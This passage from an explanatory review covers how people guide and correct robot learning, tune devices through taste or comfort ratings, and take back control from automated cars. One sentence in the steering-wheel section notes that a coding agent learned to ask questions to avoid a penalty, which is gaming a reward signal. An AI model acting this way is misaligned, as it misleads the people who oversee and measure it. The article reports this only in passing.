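These measures don't take the camera images into account. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that actions have to be consistent relative to what the policy observes. A person guiding a robot arm by hand may push harder when they feel resistance. If the policy receives only images, it may be trained on two nearly identical scenes followed by different actions, although the person had a good reason for the difference.

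### Why not guide every demonstration by hand?

Li and colleagues also had 12 students, half of them with experience in training robots, try all three methods. The students needed less practice with hand guidance and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more physically demanding. Most preferred it for a single task. For collecting many demonstrations, most chose the VR controller or the spacemouse, since hand guidance is tiring and the robot has to repeat every demonstration.

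The researchers therefore mixed a small number of hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. On the drawer and glass tasks, the best mixed policies did about 20% better on average than policies trained on demonstrations from one method. On the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, against 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one success in 20 trials. The clearer benefit is that mixing gave results similar to hand guidance with much less physical work. The researchers left the sanitiser task out of this test, and mixing would not help there because the hand-guided data were poor.

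### Joysticks and gestures

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of guiding a robot: hand guidance, a joystick (a gamepad) and hand gestures. Eight people recorded 168 demonstrations of picking up a peg, touching a target with a probe and wrapping a cable. The robot then replayed nearly every demonstration at least three times.

| Measure | Hand guidance | Joystick | Gestures |
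|---|---|---|---|
| Replay success, peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Replay success, probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Replay success, cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Average duration, peg | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Average duration, probe | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Average duration, cable | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

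The joystick did best with the peg, which mostly required moving straight down and closing the gripper. It was much slower for the probe and cable, because people had to split each movement into separate shifts and rotations. It was also the least physically demanding method. Gesture control had tracking errors, but two people still preferred it overall. The workload averages are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of the eight people answered those questions.

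The demonstration times understate how long hand guidance takes if the robot has to repeat each hand-guided movement before training. If the repetition takes as long as the demonstration, the peg task takes about 35 seconds by hand and 26 by joystick. The cable task is still faster by hand, taking 48 seconds compared with 65 by joystick.

Vanc and colleagues measured how well recordings replayed, but did not train a policy on them. A replay succeeds if one recording works in the situation where the person made it. A set of such recordings could still be too inconsistent to learn from, or too similar to one another to prepare a robot for a new situation.

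### Fast movements

A robot can handle drawers and pegs slowly, but some tasks need a quick flick. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people use a VR controller and a spacemouse for two slow tasks and two fast ones. Success rates on the slow tasks did not differ significantly between the devices (94.0% with VR and 84.0% with the spacemouse on one task, 77.7% and 76.7% on the other). On the fast tasks, people flipped an object in a pan in 31.2% of attempts with VR and in none with the spacemouse, and they pulled a sheet of paper from under a bottle in 50.9% of attempts with VR and 33.3% with the spacemouse.

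A spacemouse sets the robot's speed, and its software smooths the input, so a sudden twist of the hand becomes a steady rotation. A VR controller passes the sudden twist on to the robot. This sometimes caused failures, because people moved so fast that they triggered the robot's speed limit.

Everyone used VR first, so practice may have improved their results with the spacemouse, and tiredness may have worsened them. Most people preferred VR, and they rated its workload lower. The 12 students in Li and colleagues' study tended to find VR more demanding and frustrating than the spacemouse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues did not train policies either, so their results show which device allows fast demonstrations, but not how well a robot would learn from them.

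### Letting the operator feel or see force

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of touch while keeping the device the same. People used a leader arm to control a robot in a simulator. The simulator was trained on real recordings and predicted both images and forces. In one condition, motors in the leader arm reproduced the predicted forces. In the other, they did not, but the software still recorded the forces for training. The researchers then trained policies on 50 demonstrations from each condition and tested them on a real robot.

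| Task | Demonstrations in 10 minutes, with touch | Without touch | Robot successes out of 20, with touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 26 | 21 | 19 | 14 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 19 | 8 | 19 | 5 |
| Tip a box upright | 22 | 14 | 16 | 6 |

Since both policies learned from the same number of demonstrations, the gap in robot success reflects the quality of the demonstrations. The gap may be smaller outside a simulator, because a real whiteboard stops the arm even if the operator feels nothing. In the simulator, people could push the virtual arm into positions that the simulator had never learned to predict.

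Other studies found that feeling force helps. In *PACE* (2026), people demonstrated how to insert keys and plugs. Without force feedback, they succeeded less than 30% of the time on four of the five types, too rarely to collect enough data to compare policies. With a three-pin plug, the pins disappear from view just before they go in, so the operator has to rely on contact. In a simulated lifting task in *ACE-F* (2025), people succeeded about equally often with and without force feedback, but the policy trained on the force-feedback demonstrations did much better, possibly because the actions were more consistent.

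Operators can also be shown force information visually. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that showing operators force and touch readings raised successful gear-assembly demonstrations from 85 to 93 out of 100 and cut the time from 75 to 65 minutes.

People can demonstrate a task without a robot, using only a hand-held or worn interface. In *FOMI* (2026), the success rate was 70.5% with 25 demonstrations per task made by steering the robot, and 42.0% with 25 made without it. In the 30 minutes needed for 25 steered demonstrations, people could have made about 53 without the robot, and 50 of those gave a success rate of 59.1%. Steering therefore gave better results for about the same collection time, but it requires a robot for every person collecting data.

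### Taking over from a running robot

Demonstrations usually show a task going well, so they contain few examples of recovering from the robot's own mistakes. Recordings of interventions, in which a person takes over while the robot is running, can provide these examples.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates three decisions about takeovers: who calls for one, when it happens and how much weight the recording gets. In a human-gated system, a person watches and decides when to step in, while in a robot-gated system the software requests help.

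In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) describe a robot-gated system that compares the camera view and the planned movement with earlier successful runs. It gives the operator control after several poor matches in a row. While the operator works, the software keeps checking what the policy would do, and it returns control to the policy after several good matches. It stores only the operator's part of the run, and only if the run succeeds. They report higher success after retraining, and less operator time, than when people decided when to take over.

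### Why a correction can be a bad example

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it. HG-DAgger, a widely used method from 2019, trains the policy to reproduce whatever the person did after taking over. This assumes that people step in at the right moment and then act well.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while. The robot's action at that moment was about as good as its actions at other times, so a takeover does not mark a particular bad move. People's corrections were also worse than the demonstrations they gave from the start of a task. The researchers judged quality with policies they had trained, which may undervalue a different but valid approach, such as grasping an object from the other side.

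Late takeovers also raise the same credit-assignment problem as facial expressions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) explains that the longer a person waits, the more actions could have caused the takeover.

An algorithm can treat a correction as a sign that the person preferred their own action to the robot's, instead of copying it. This comparison is narrower than the choice model described earlier, which compares a push with every other push the person could have given. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records both actions whenever someone takes over with a spacemouse. Training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's, but only while the person's action still seems better. The policy also learns from its own successes and failures.

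| Task | HG-DAgger: copying only | SiLRI: copying and trial and error | OHP-RL: comparison and trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 66% | 68% |
| Move a sandbag, with rough corrections | – | 30% | 52% |

Much of the gain over HG-DAgger probably comes from trial and error, since SiLRI also beats HG-DAgger on every task. The last row is a better test of how to interpret a correction. In that test, operators only moved the arm out of danger and did not bring it closer to the goal. The method that copied corrections lost 36 points, while the one that compared actions lost 16.

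Teegavarapu and colleagues use a person's corrections as hints about what to try. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for acting like the person, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. The method doesn't credit the bonus to actions before the takeover, because otherwise the robot could learn to value getting stuck. On real robots, success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

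### Weighing corrections by their consistency

A correction may be reliable in one respect and careless in another. Someone lining up a plug may always raise the arm by the same amount but turn the wrist differently each time. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, train a model to predict how a person would correct a planned movement and how much such corrections vary in each direction or joint. The penalty for departing from the predicted correction is the average, over all these dimensions, of

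(robot's action − predicted correction)² / predicted variance

In corrections to a robot plugging in a phone charger, the spread (standard deviation) was about three times as large in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. The formula divides by the square of the spread, so the same departure can count about nine times as much in the most consistent joint. The robot is freer to find a better movement by trial and error where corrections vary.

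The table compares BEE with the policy before this training and with RLT, a similar method that uses corrections without weighing them by consistency.

| Task | Before | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| **Average success** | **38.8%** | **57.5%** | **91.2%** |
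| Share of training steps under human control | – | 49.0% | 30.5% |

A third method, DSRL, averaged 42.1%, but it cannot use corrections. BEE's lead over RLT is partly because it learns faster, as RLT reached 96.7% on the phone charger with about three times as much data. Tests in which Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system give stronger evidence for the weighting. When they trained directly on the raw corrections, or gave all joints the same weight, success at hanging the packet fell well below BEE's.

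If an operator always tilts the gripper too far, BEE would treat the tilt as reliable and keep the robot close to that angle. Corrections from several operators could reveal such habits, but the researchers leave that to future work.

### Learning from a clumsy takeover

Taking over is especially hard with a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator wears a VR headset and motion-capture equipment and must match the paused robot's posture before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or spend time adjusting. When the researchers used HG-DAgger to copy these interventions, the robot also hesitated and did worse than a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations.

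ROVE divides each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. A second model learns to estimate how promising each moment is, both from these runs and from videos of people doing the task. A penalty at the end of the adjustment keeps the awkward part from counting as good recovery. The robot's policy then learns to favour actions that improve the estimate. Over three rounds of runs and interventions, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster.

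The researchers also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and kept other settings the same, which lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. Each version had 20 trials, so the difference is three successes, and the exact benefit of separating out the adjustment is uncertain.

### Corrections by drawing, pointing and language

Some systems need much less from a person than a full movement. In Zou, Shi and colleagues' *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person draws a path on the camera image, marks a target point or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft movement, which the robot's policy refines. The person's input has the most influence at first, and the policy gradually takes over again.

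Zou and colleagues then retrained policies on the corrected runs for two or three rounds. For one policy on three tasks, the average success rate rose by 15.5%, and the average number of human inputs fell from 2.86 to 1.60. For three policies on a bread-insertion task, success rose by 21.3% and inputs fell from 2.60 to 0.47. Six first-time users with five minutes of instruction made about as much progress on the task as experienced users, but needed more inputs.

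Successful runs were not always good training data. The researchers retrained policies on 20 successful runs, chosen either at random or because they resembled expert demonstrations and were reasonable in length. Policies trained on the random selection moved the robot more jitterily and did worse on all three tasks. The researchers did not compare drawn corrections with ones made by steering the robot. Their system cannot yet control a hand with several fingers.

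Spoken corrections would leave both of a person's hands free, but recent experiments on correcting robots with language have mostly used text. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), for example, people typed corrections while watching a simulated robot arm.

Text experiments can still reveal problems that would also affect spoken guidance. In *RoboThink* (2026), an AI agent corrected a robot's written instruction after the robot had started on the wrong task. One policy then completed the right task in only 7% of episodes, because it was poor at continuing from where it was. When the robot first retraced its movements, it succeeded in 91%. A spoken correction such as "no, the other cup" may therefore fail even if the robot recognises every word, unless the robot can also return to a position from which it can do the task.

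## How are human taste, smell, hearing and comfort used to tune a system?

Only the person eating a cookie can judge how it tastes, and only the person wearing a leg brace knows how it feels, whereas anyone can check whether a robot has opened a drawer. When a system is tuned for taste or comfort, it should improve that person's sensation, and each measurement requires a batch of cookies or several minutes of walking. Researchers therefore often use Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a good setting in as few trials as possible.

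### Choosing the next setting to try

The method repeats four steps:

1. Try a setting, such as a recipe with a certain amount of sugar.
2. Collect a rating from one or more people.
3. Update a model of the rating surface, meaning the score that each possible setting would get.
4. Use the model to choose the next setting.

The model is usually a Gaussian process. For every setting, tried or untried, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings get similar scores, so a rating for 200 g of sugar makes the prediction for 210 g much more certain and the prediction for 400 g only slightly more certain.

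Always picking the highest predicted score would keep the search close to the first decent recipe. A common alternative is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average, over all the scores the model considers possible, of

max(0, new score − best score so far)

Suppose the best recipe so far scores 5.0 out of 7. The model predicts 5.1 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.8 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.11 for A and 0.23 for B. The algorithm therefore tries B, which has only a 40% chance of beating 5.0 but could beat it by a lot.

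### Google's cookies

In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (2017), Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues used this method to develop chocolate chip cookies. They baked 90 recipes at Google's Pittsburgh office and 54 at its California headquarters. The first recipes varied the salt, sugar, share of brown sugar, vanilla, and amount and type of chocolate. Later recipes also varied the butter, egg and baking soda, and added orange extract and cayenne pepper.

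In Pittsburgh, about 31 people at each tasting filled in a form comparing each recipe with a control cookie. The form first used a five-point scale, then a seven-point one after two tasters found the first too coarse. In California, the cookies were served as an ordinary lunch dessert, and chefs could edit or veto a recipe before baking it. Diners rated the cookies from 1 to 7 on a tablet near the exit, with a median of about 56 ratings per recipe. The best recipe averaged 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent".

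The table gives amounts per 167 g of flour. "Predicted" recipes are those with the highest score according to the final model.

| Recipe | Sugar | Cayenne | Orange extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, best rated | 108 g | 1/4 tsp | 3/8 tsp |
| Pittsburgh, predicted | 262 g | 1/4 tsp | 3/8 tsp |
| California, best rated | 127 g | 1/8 tsp | 0.12 tsp |
| California, predicted | 90 g | 0.001 tsp | 0.126 tsp |
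| Original Toll House recipe | 315 g | – | – |

The researchers report that California's cookies had much less sugar, but this is true only of the predicted recipes. Among the best-rated cookies, the Californian one had slightly more. The two Pittsburgh recipes differ so much in sugar that tasters may have liked a wide range of amounts. The predicted Californian recipe also has 90 g of sugar, the least the algorithm could try, so the search did not establish the best amount for California.

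Kochanski and colleagues estimated the improvement by comparing the model's prediction for the best recipe with its predictions for random recipes. In California, the best recipe's prediction was 1.8 standard deviations above the average for random ones. This estimate relies on the model being right. A stronger test would be to bake the predicted recipe and a standard one and have new tasters compare them without knowing which was which.

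An average score also hides disagreement. If half the tasters give a peppery cookie 7 and half give it 3, it averages 5, the same as a plain cookie that everyone gives 5. The tasters did disagree about cayenne, and the researchers suggest personalising cookies instead of optimising for the average.

Golovin (2024) reports that Google Vizier, the software used in the cookie study, has run millions of optimisations for research and production systems at Google. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which cites that study, presents one of a family of methods that learn from choices between options instead of from scores.

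### Predicting what a molecule smells like

Perfume makers want to know how a molecule smells before they produce it, which is difficult because similar molecules can smell very different. *Hierarchies of smell* shows with examples that adding a single methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogen atoms) can leave the smell unchanged or remove it completely. The data used to train models to predict smell come from people, mostly trained experts. *DeepNose*, which describes a neural network for this task, lists collections that cover thousands of molecules. These collections often record only whether a word such as "sweet" applies, and not how strongly.

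In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on descriptions of this kind and tested it on 400 molecules it had not seen. A trained panel smelled and rated the same molecules, and the network's predictions were closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's ratings were. Any one person's ratings contain errors that averaging reduces, so this result does not mean that the network could replace a panel. The network also cannot predict how a particular customer will differ from the average.

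More recent work has moved from fixed lists of words to free descriptions of smells. *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, published in 2026, introduces ODIEU, a benchmark for such descriptions. It also reports that DeepNose's internal representation of smells could predict an earlier odour map with a correlation of 0.85. The two models therefore organise smells in much the same way, though this may partly be because such models are often trained on the same few datasets.

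### Tuning an exoskeleton by breath or by feel

An exoskeleton is a powered brace that helps the wearer's joints move. Its software has to time each push to the wearer's stride, and the right timing differs from person to person. Researchers have mostly tuned exoskeletons to reduce the energy that walking takes, which they estimate from the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out.

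Breath measurements are noisy and slow. Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters* that the usual method takes four to six minutes of walking per setting, because breathing lags behind effort. They reduced this to about two minutes by assuming that the response approaches its new level exponentially, covering 63% of the change in 42 seconds and 94% in two minutes. Software can then estimate the rest. In their test, people walked without an exoskeleton in time with a metronome, and Bayesian optimisation found a step rate close to the most efficient one in about 12 minutes.

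Wearers can judge a setting much faster by feel. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people with no exoskeleton experience used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while walking. They spent an average of 18.7 seconds on each setting and found one they liked in 10.9 minutes. Walking then took 16.6% less energy than with the exoskeleton's assistance turned off, and an estimated 13.1% less than without the device. Participants also felt less in control of their movement, with an average score of 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.80 when the assistance was off.

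It is unclear how much of the energy saving came from the tuning. Energy use did not change significantly when the researchers shifted any one of the preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride, so a good standard setting might have saved many wearers about as much. Measuring energy use at the starting setting, which was the same for everyone, would help show how much the tuning contributed.

An algorithm can also choose the settings, so that the wearer only has to compare them. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six parameters for five people, who each compared 20 pairs of settings. If someone had no preference, the algorithm recorded one vote for each setting, which left the predicted scores unchanged but made them more certain. A session took about 21 minutes and ended with a few checks in which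 wearers chose between the tuned setting and a random one. They preferred the tuned setting 90.7% of the time, but random settings are a weak baseline, and wearers were less likely to pick the tuned setting when the random one resembled it.

### Do comfort and energy use lead to the same setting?

In an early experiment, reported in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (Young, Foss and colleagues, 2017), ten people tried eight timings of assistance from a hip exoskeleton and compared each with the one before. Their preferences were not significantly related to energy use. Nine of the ten preferred help with swinging the leg forward, although help with pushing it back tended to save more energy.

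Exoskeleton wearers cannot easily feel how much energy the device saves them. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022) found in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* that energy use had to change by 22.7% on average before wearers could identify the direction of the change 75% of the time. The best exoskeletons at the time saved about 14%. A wearer's preference is therefore poor evidence about energy use, but it can still be good evidence about comfort.

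In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) optimised comfort and energy use together. Three people walked with 24 settings for three minutes each, while a mask measured their breathing and they rated their comfort from 1 to 5 on a tablet. The algorithm modelled each measure separately and searched for the Pareto set, the settings at which comfort cannot improve without using more energy and energy use cannot fall without reducing comfort.

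One wearer was most comfortable with the exoskeleton off, but the most efficient setting for that person used nearly the maximum torque for lifting the leg. For another, who had worn the device before, strong assistance was both comfortable and efficient. In follow-up walks with three settings from each person's Pareto set, the models correctly predicted which of two settings would be more comfortable or more efficient in 17 of 18 comparisons. The procedure took three to four hours per person, and three wearers are too few to show how often comfort and efficiency conflict.

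The conflict matters more in rehabilitation, where the most comfortable setting may do little to improve a patient's walking. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026) studied a device that stimulates leg muscles electrically. Nine stroke survivors compared settings by feel, and 36 clinicians compared them from videos. The researchers modelled how each setting would affect the patients' gait and how much patients and clinicians would like it. The models predicted that the best settings for gait would rate poorly on preference, and vice versa.

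The researchers compromise by considering only settings that should improve selected features of the person's gait, then picking the one that people like most. In an analysis of the recorded data, this method improved preference without making those features worse. They have not yet reported using it to tune the device while someone walks.

### Choosing a hearing-aid setting by ear

Standard formulas for hearing aids give two people with the same hearing thresholds the same amplification, even if one finds it too loud. *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* reports that many people can reliably adjust the amplification themselves. Another option is to play two settings and ask the listener which sounds better. Researchers have used such comparisons for nearly half a century because they are simple and place little demand on memory, according to *A Review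 of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*.

Comparing every pair of settings soon becomes impractical. Three loudness levels in each of five frequency bands give 243 settings and 29,403 pairs. In *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization*, a 2022 study with ten people, an algorithm instead inferred each person's preferred levels in five bands from their responses during a training session. The listeners preferred the personalised fitting to the standard one by a factor of about ten, and it did not make speech harder for them to understand. The researchers still planned to run the training in everyday surroundings, where the preferred setting may depend on background noise.

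Few clinics work this way. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists, of whom 58% used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise. Paired comparisons take too long for a normal appointment, so methods that need fewer of them could help more than small gains in accuracy.

### Adaptation, fatigue and individual differences

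The score a person gives a setting can change as they get used to a device, but standard Bayesian optimisation assumes it stays the same apart from random error. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which wearers' energy use kept falling with practice until they had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) cites about 330 minutes for a person and an exoskeleton to adapt to each other. Eleven minutes of tuning therefore finds the setting a beginner prefers, and the wearer may want a different one a week later.

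In pilot tests, Janwani and colleagues noticed that wearers often changed their minds about comfort during a single trial, so they asked for a rating every minute. The algorithm could then use up to three ratings of each setting.

Fatigue can make later settings seem worse than earlier ones. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) points out that collecting preferences readily tires exoskeleton wearers. Liu and colleagues gave people a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking. Choe and colleagues had patients walk without assistance before each new setting and measured the change in gait from that baseline. The control cookie in Pittsburgh served a similar purpose. Tasters there ate about 13 half-cookies each, and they may enjoy every cookie less once they are full. If they taste the control again, its score should fall along with the new cookie's, and the difference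 between the two may stay about the same.

People's preferences still differ when everyone is rested. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Body measurements may not help predict these differences. In a University of Michigan study of ankle exoskeletons, height and weight had no effect on the settings people preferred, according to Robohub's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

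Adaptation, fatigue and random error can look alike in a single session. Researchers can start to separate them by repeating a few early settings at the end of the session and again on another day. If all the scores fall by the end but recover after a rest, fatigue is the likely cause. If the person's ranking of the settings changes and stays changed, they have probably adapted, and the algorithm should give the older ratings less weight.

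## Which warnings bring a person back to the controls in time?

People tuning an exoskeleton can take minutes to make a judgment, but a driver whose automated car cannot handle the road ahead may have only a few seconds to take over. Driving is the best-measured case of a person supervising a machine that acts in real time.

A car with partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without being told. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a warning to resume control.

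### From the warning to the first action

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of takeover experiments. It divides a takeover into noticing the warning, understanding the situation, choosing a response, putting hands and feet back on the controls, and acting. Takeover time is measured from the warning, or from when the hazard appears if there is no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It therefore doesn't show whether the driver understood the situation before acting.

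The meta-analysis covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows differences between conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |
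| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |

At 70 mph, a car travels 44 metres in 1.41 seconds. The figures for sound, vibration and closed eyes each come from five studies or fewer, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

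When takeovers were slower on average, their times also varied more (a correlation of 0.82). A warning that gives the average driver just enough time will therefore come too late for many others, especially in conditions with slow takeovers.

### Sound, vibration and light

Sound and vibration can reach a driver who is looking at a phone, but a visual warning works only if the driver sees it. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time*, combined 308 studies of driving warnings, including warnings for people driving manually. Compared with no warning, sound shortened response times by 0.98 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.61) and vibration by 0.77 (0.22 to 1.32). Visual warnings did not shorten them significantly. Drivers responded faster to sound and vibration together than to single-channel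 warnings, but three channels were not significantly faster than two.

A meta-analysis of 19 takeover studies, *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), also found that vibration generally worked better than visual warnings, particularly when the driver was doing a visual task. Vibration in the hands often led to faster responses than vibration in the seat.

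Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) found a different result for vibration alone in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*. They tested visual and vibrating requests in a simulator with 40 people, half of whom wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise. They measured reaction time until the driver first moved the wheel or pressed the brake, and takeover time until the driver began to steer around the obstacle.

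| Request | Reaction time | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibrating seat | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

The type of request had a large effect on both reaction time (partial η² = 0.39) and takeover time (0.33). Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Vibration alone was no faster than a visual signal, perhaps because some participants had trouble feeling the seat vibrate. Blocking participants' hearing made no significant difference, but none of them reported hearing loss, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

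These times are probably shorter than they would be on a real road, because each 15-minute drive contained six takeovers and people had reason to expect one every few minutes. The situation of a driver who has gone months without a request is closer to the first takeover in the meta-analysis, which took a second longer than the next one.

### A fast takeover can be a rough one

Chu and colleagues also varied the content of the request, which was either a plain alarm, an instruction to move left or right, or a signal showing where another car was approaching. When the request was both visual and vibrating, drivers reacted fastest to the plain alarm but also drove most abruptly, with an average peak acceleration of 9.1 m/s². Showing the other car's position reduced this to 7.6 m/s². Instructions given by vibration alone worked badly. Drivers took an average of 2.94 seconds to take over, probably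 because they had to work out what an unfamiliar pattern on their back meant.

Choosing how early to warn people involves a similar trade-off. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which people reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. People with more time take longer to act partly because they don't need to hurry, so a longer takeover time is not necessarily worse.

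Many experiments tested a single warning, but a car that can predict a problem could give two. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* examines this approach. Results from Chu and colleagues suggest that the first warning should explain the situation and the second should be simple and use at least two channels. In a sudden failure, there would be time only for the second warning.

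### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it is usually right. Drivers using partial automation can usually look away without anything bad happening, so they learn to treat looking away as safe. Hart's work on workload found that watching for rare events is also tiring.

The best evidence comes from people driving ordinary cars for weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran such studies with MIT. In one, described in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They ate, groomed or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time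 from the start, possibly because the researchers had recruited frequent highway drivers for it, and the system works best on highways.

An earlier study of the same Volvo system, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. These studies show that people pay less attention as they get used to the automation, but not how much of the decline comes from trust in the system rather than boredom, which would need a different remedy.

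### Steering-wheel sensors

Measuring the turning force on the steering wheel is a cheap but indirect way to check whether the driver is paying attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, and a driver who is watching the road may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect.

The second IIHS study followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month, at a time when Autopilot relied only on such a sensor. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated because the driver was slow to respond, and after 16 of those the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

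Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel to avoid escalations, much as Cursor's coding agent learned to ask questions to avoid a penalty. They also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the time of each reminder, so measuring escalations alone would have made them seem more attentive than they were.

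### Driver-facing cameras

A camera can estimate where the driver is looking, which is more relevant, but it can miss things, as two fatal crashes in 2024 show. Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free partial automation system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

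In San Antonio, the driver alternated between the central screen and the road during the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Screen | Road | Screen | Road | Screen | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The system warned drivers after they had looked away for five straight seconds, and each brief look at the road restarted the count, so it treated a driver who kept glancing back as attentive. In the Philadelphia case, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windshield, but the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

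Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after they look away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which exceeds the ten-second limit.

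Another warning might not have prevented the crash, however. The driver had already received two warnings, at 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, and was looking at the screen again within about three seconds of the later one. If a driver keeps looking away, the car may need to slow down as well as warn them.

Other factors contributed to the crashes. The Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver of the stationary car in San Antonio was impaired by alcohol. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, as Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

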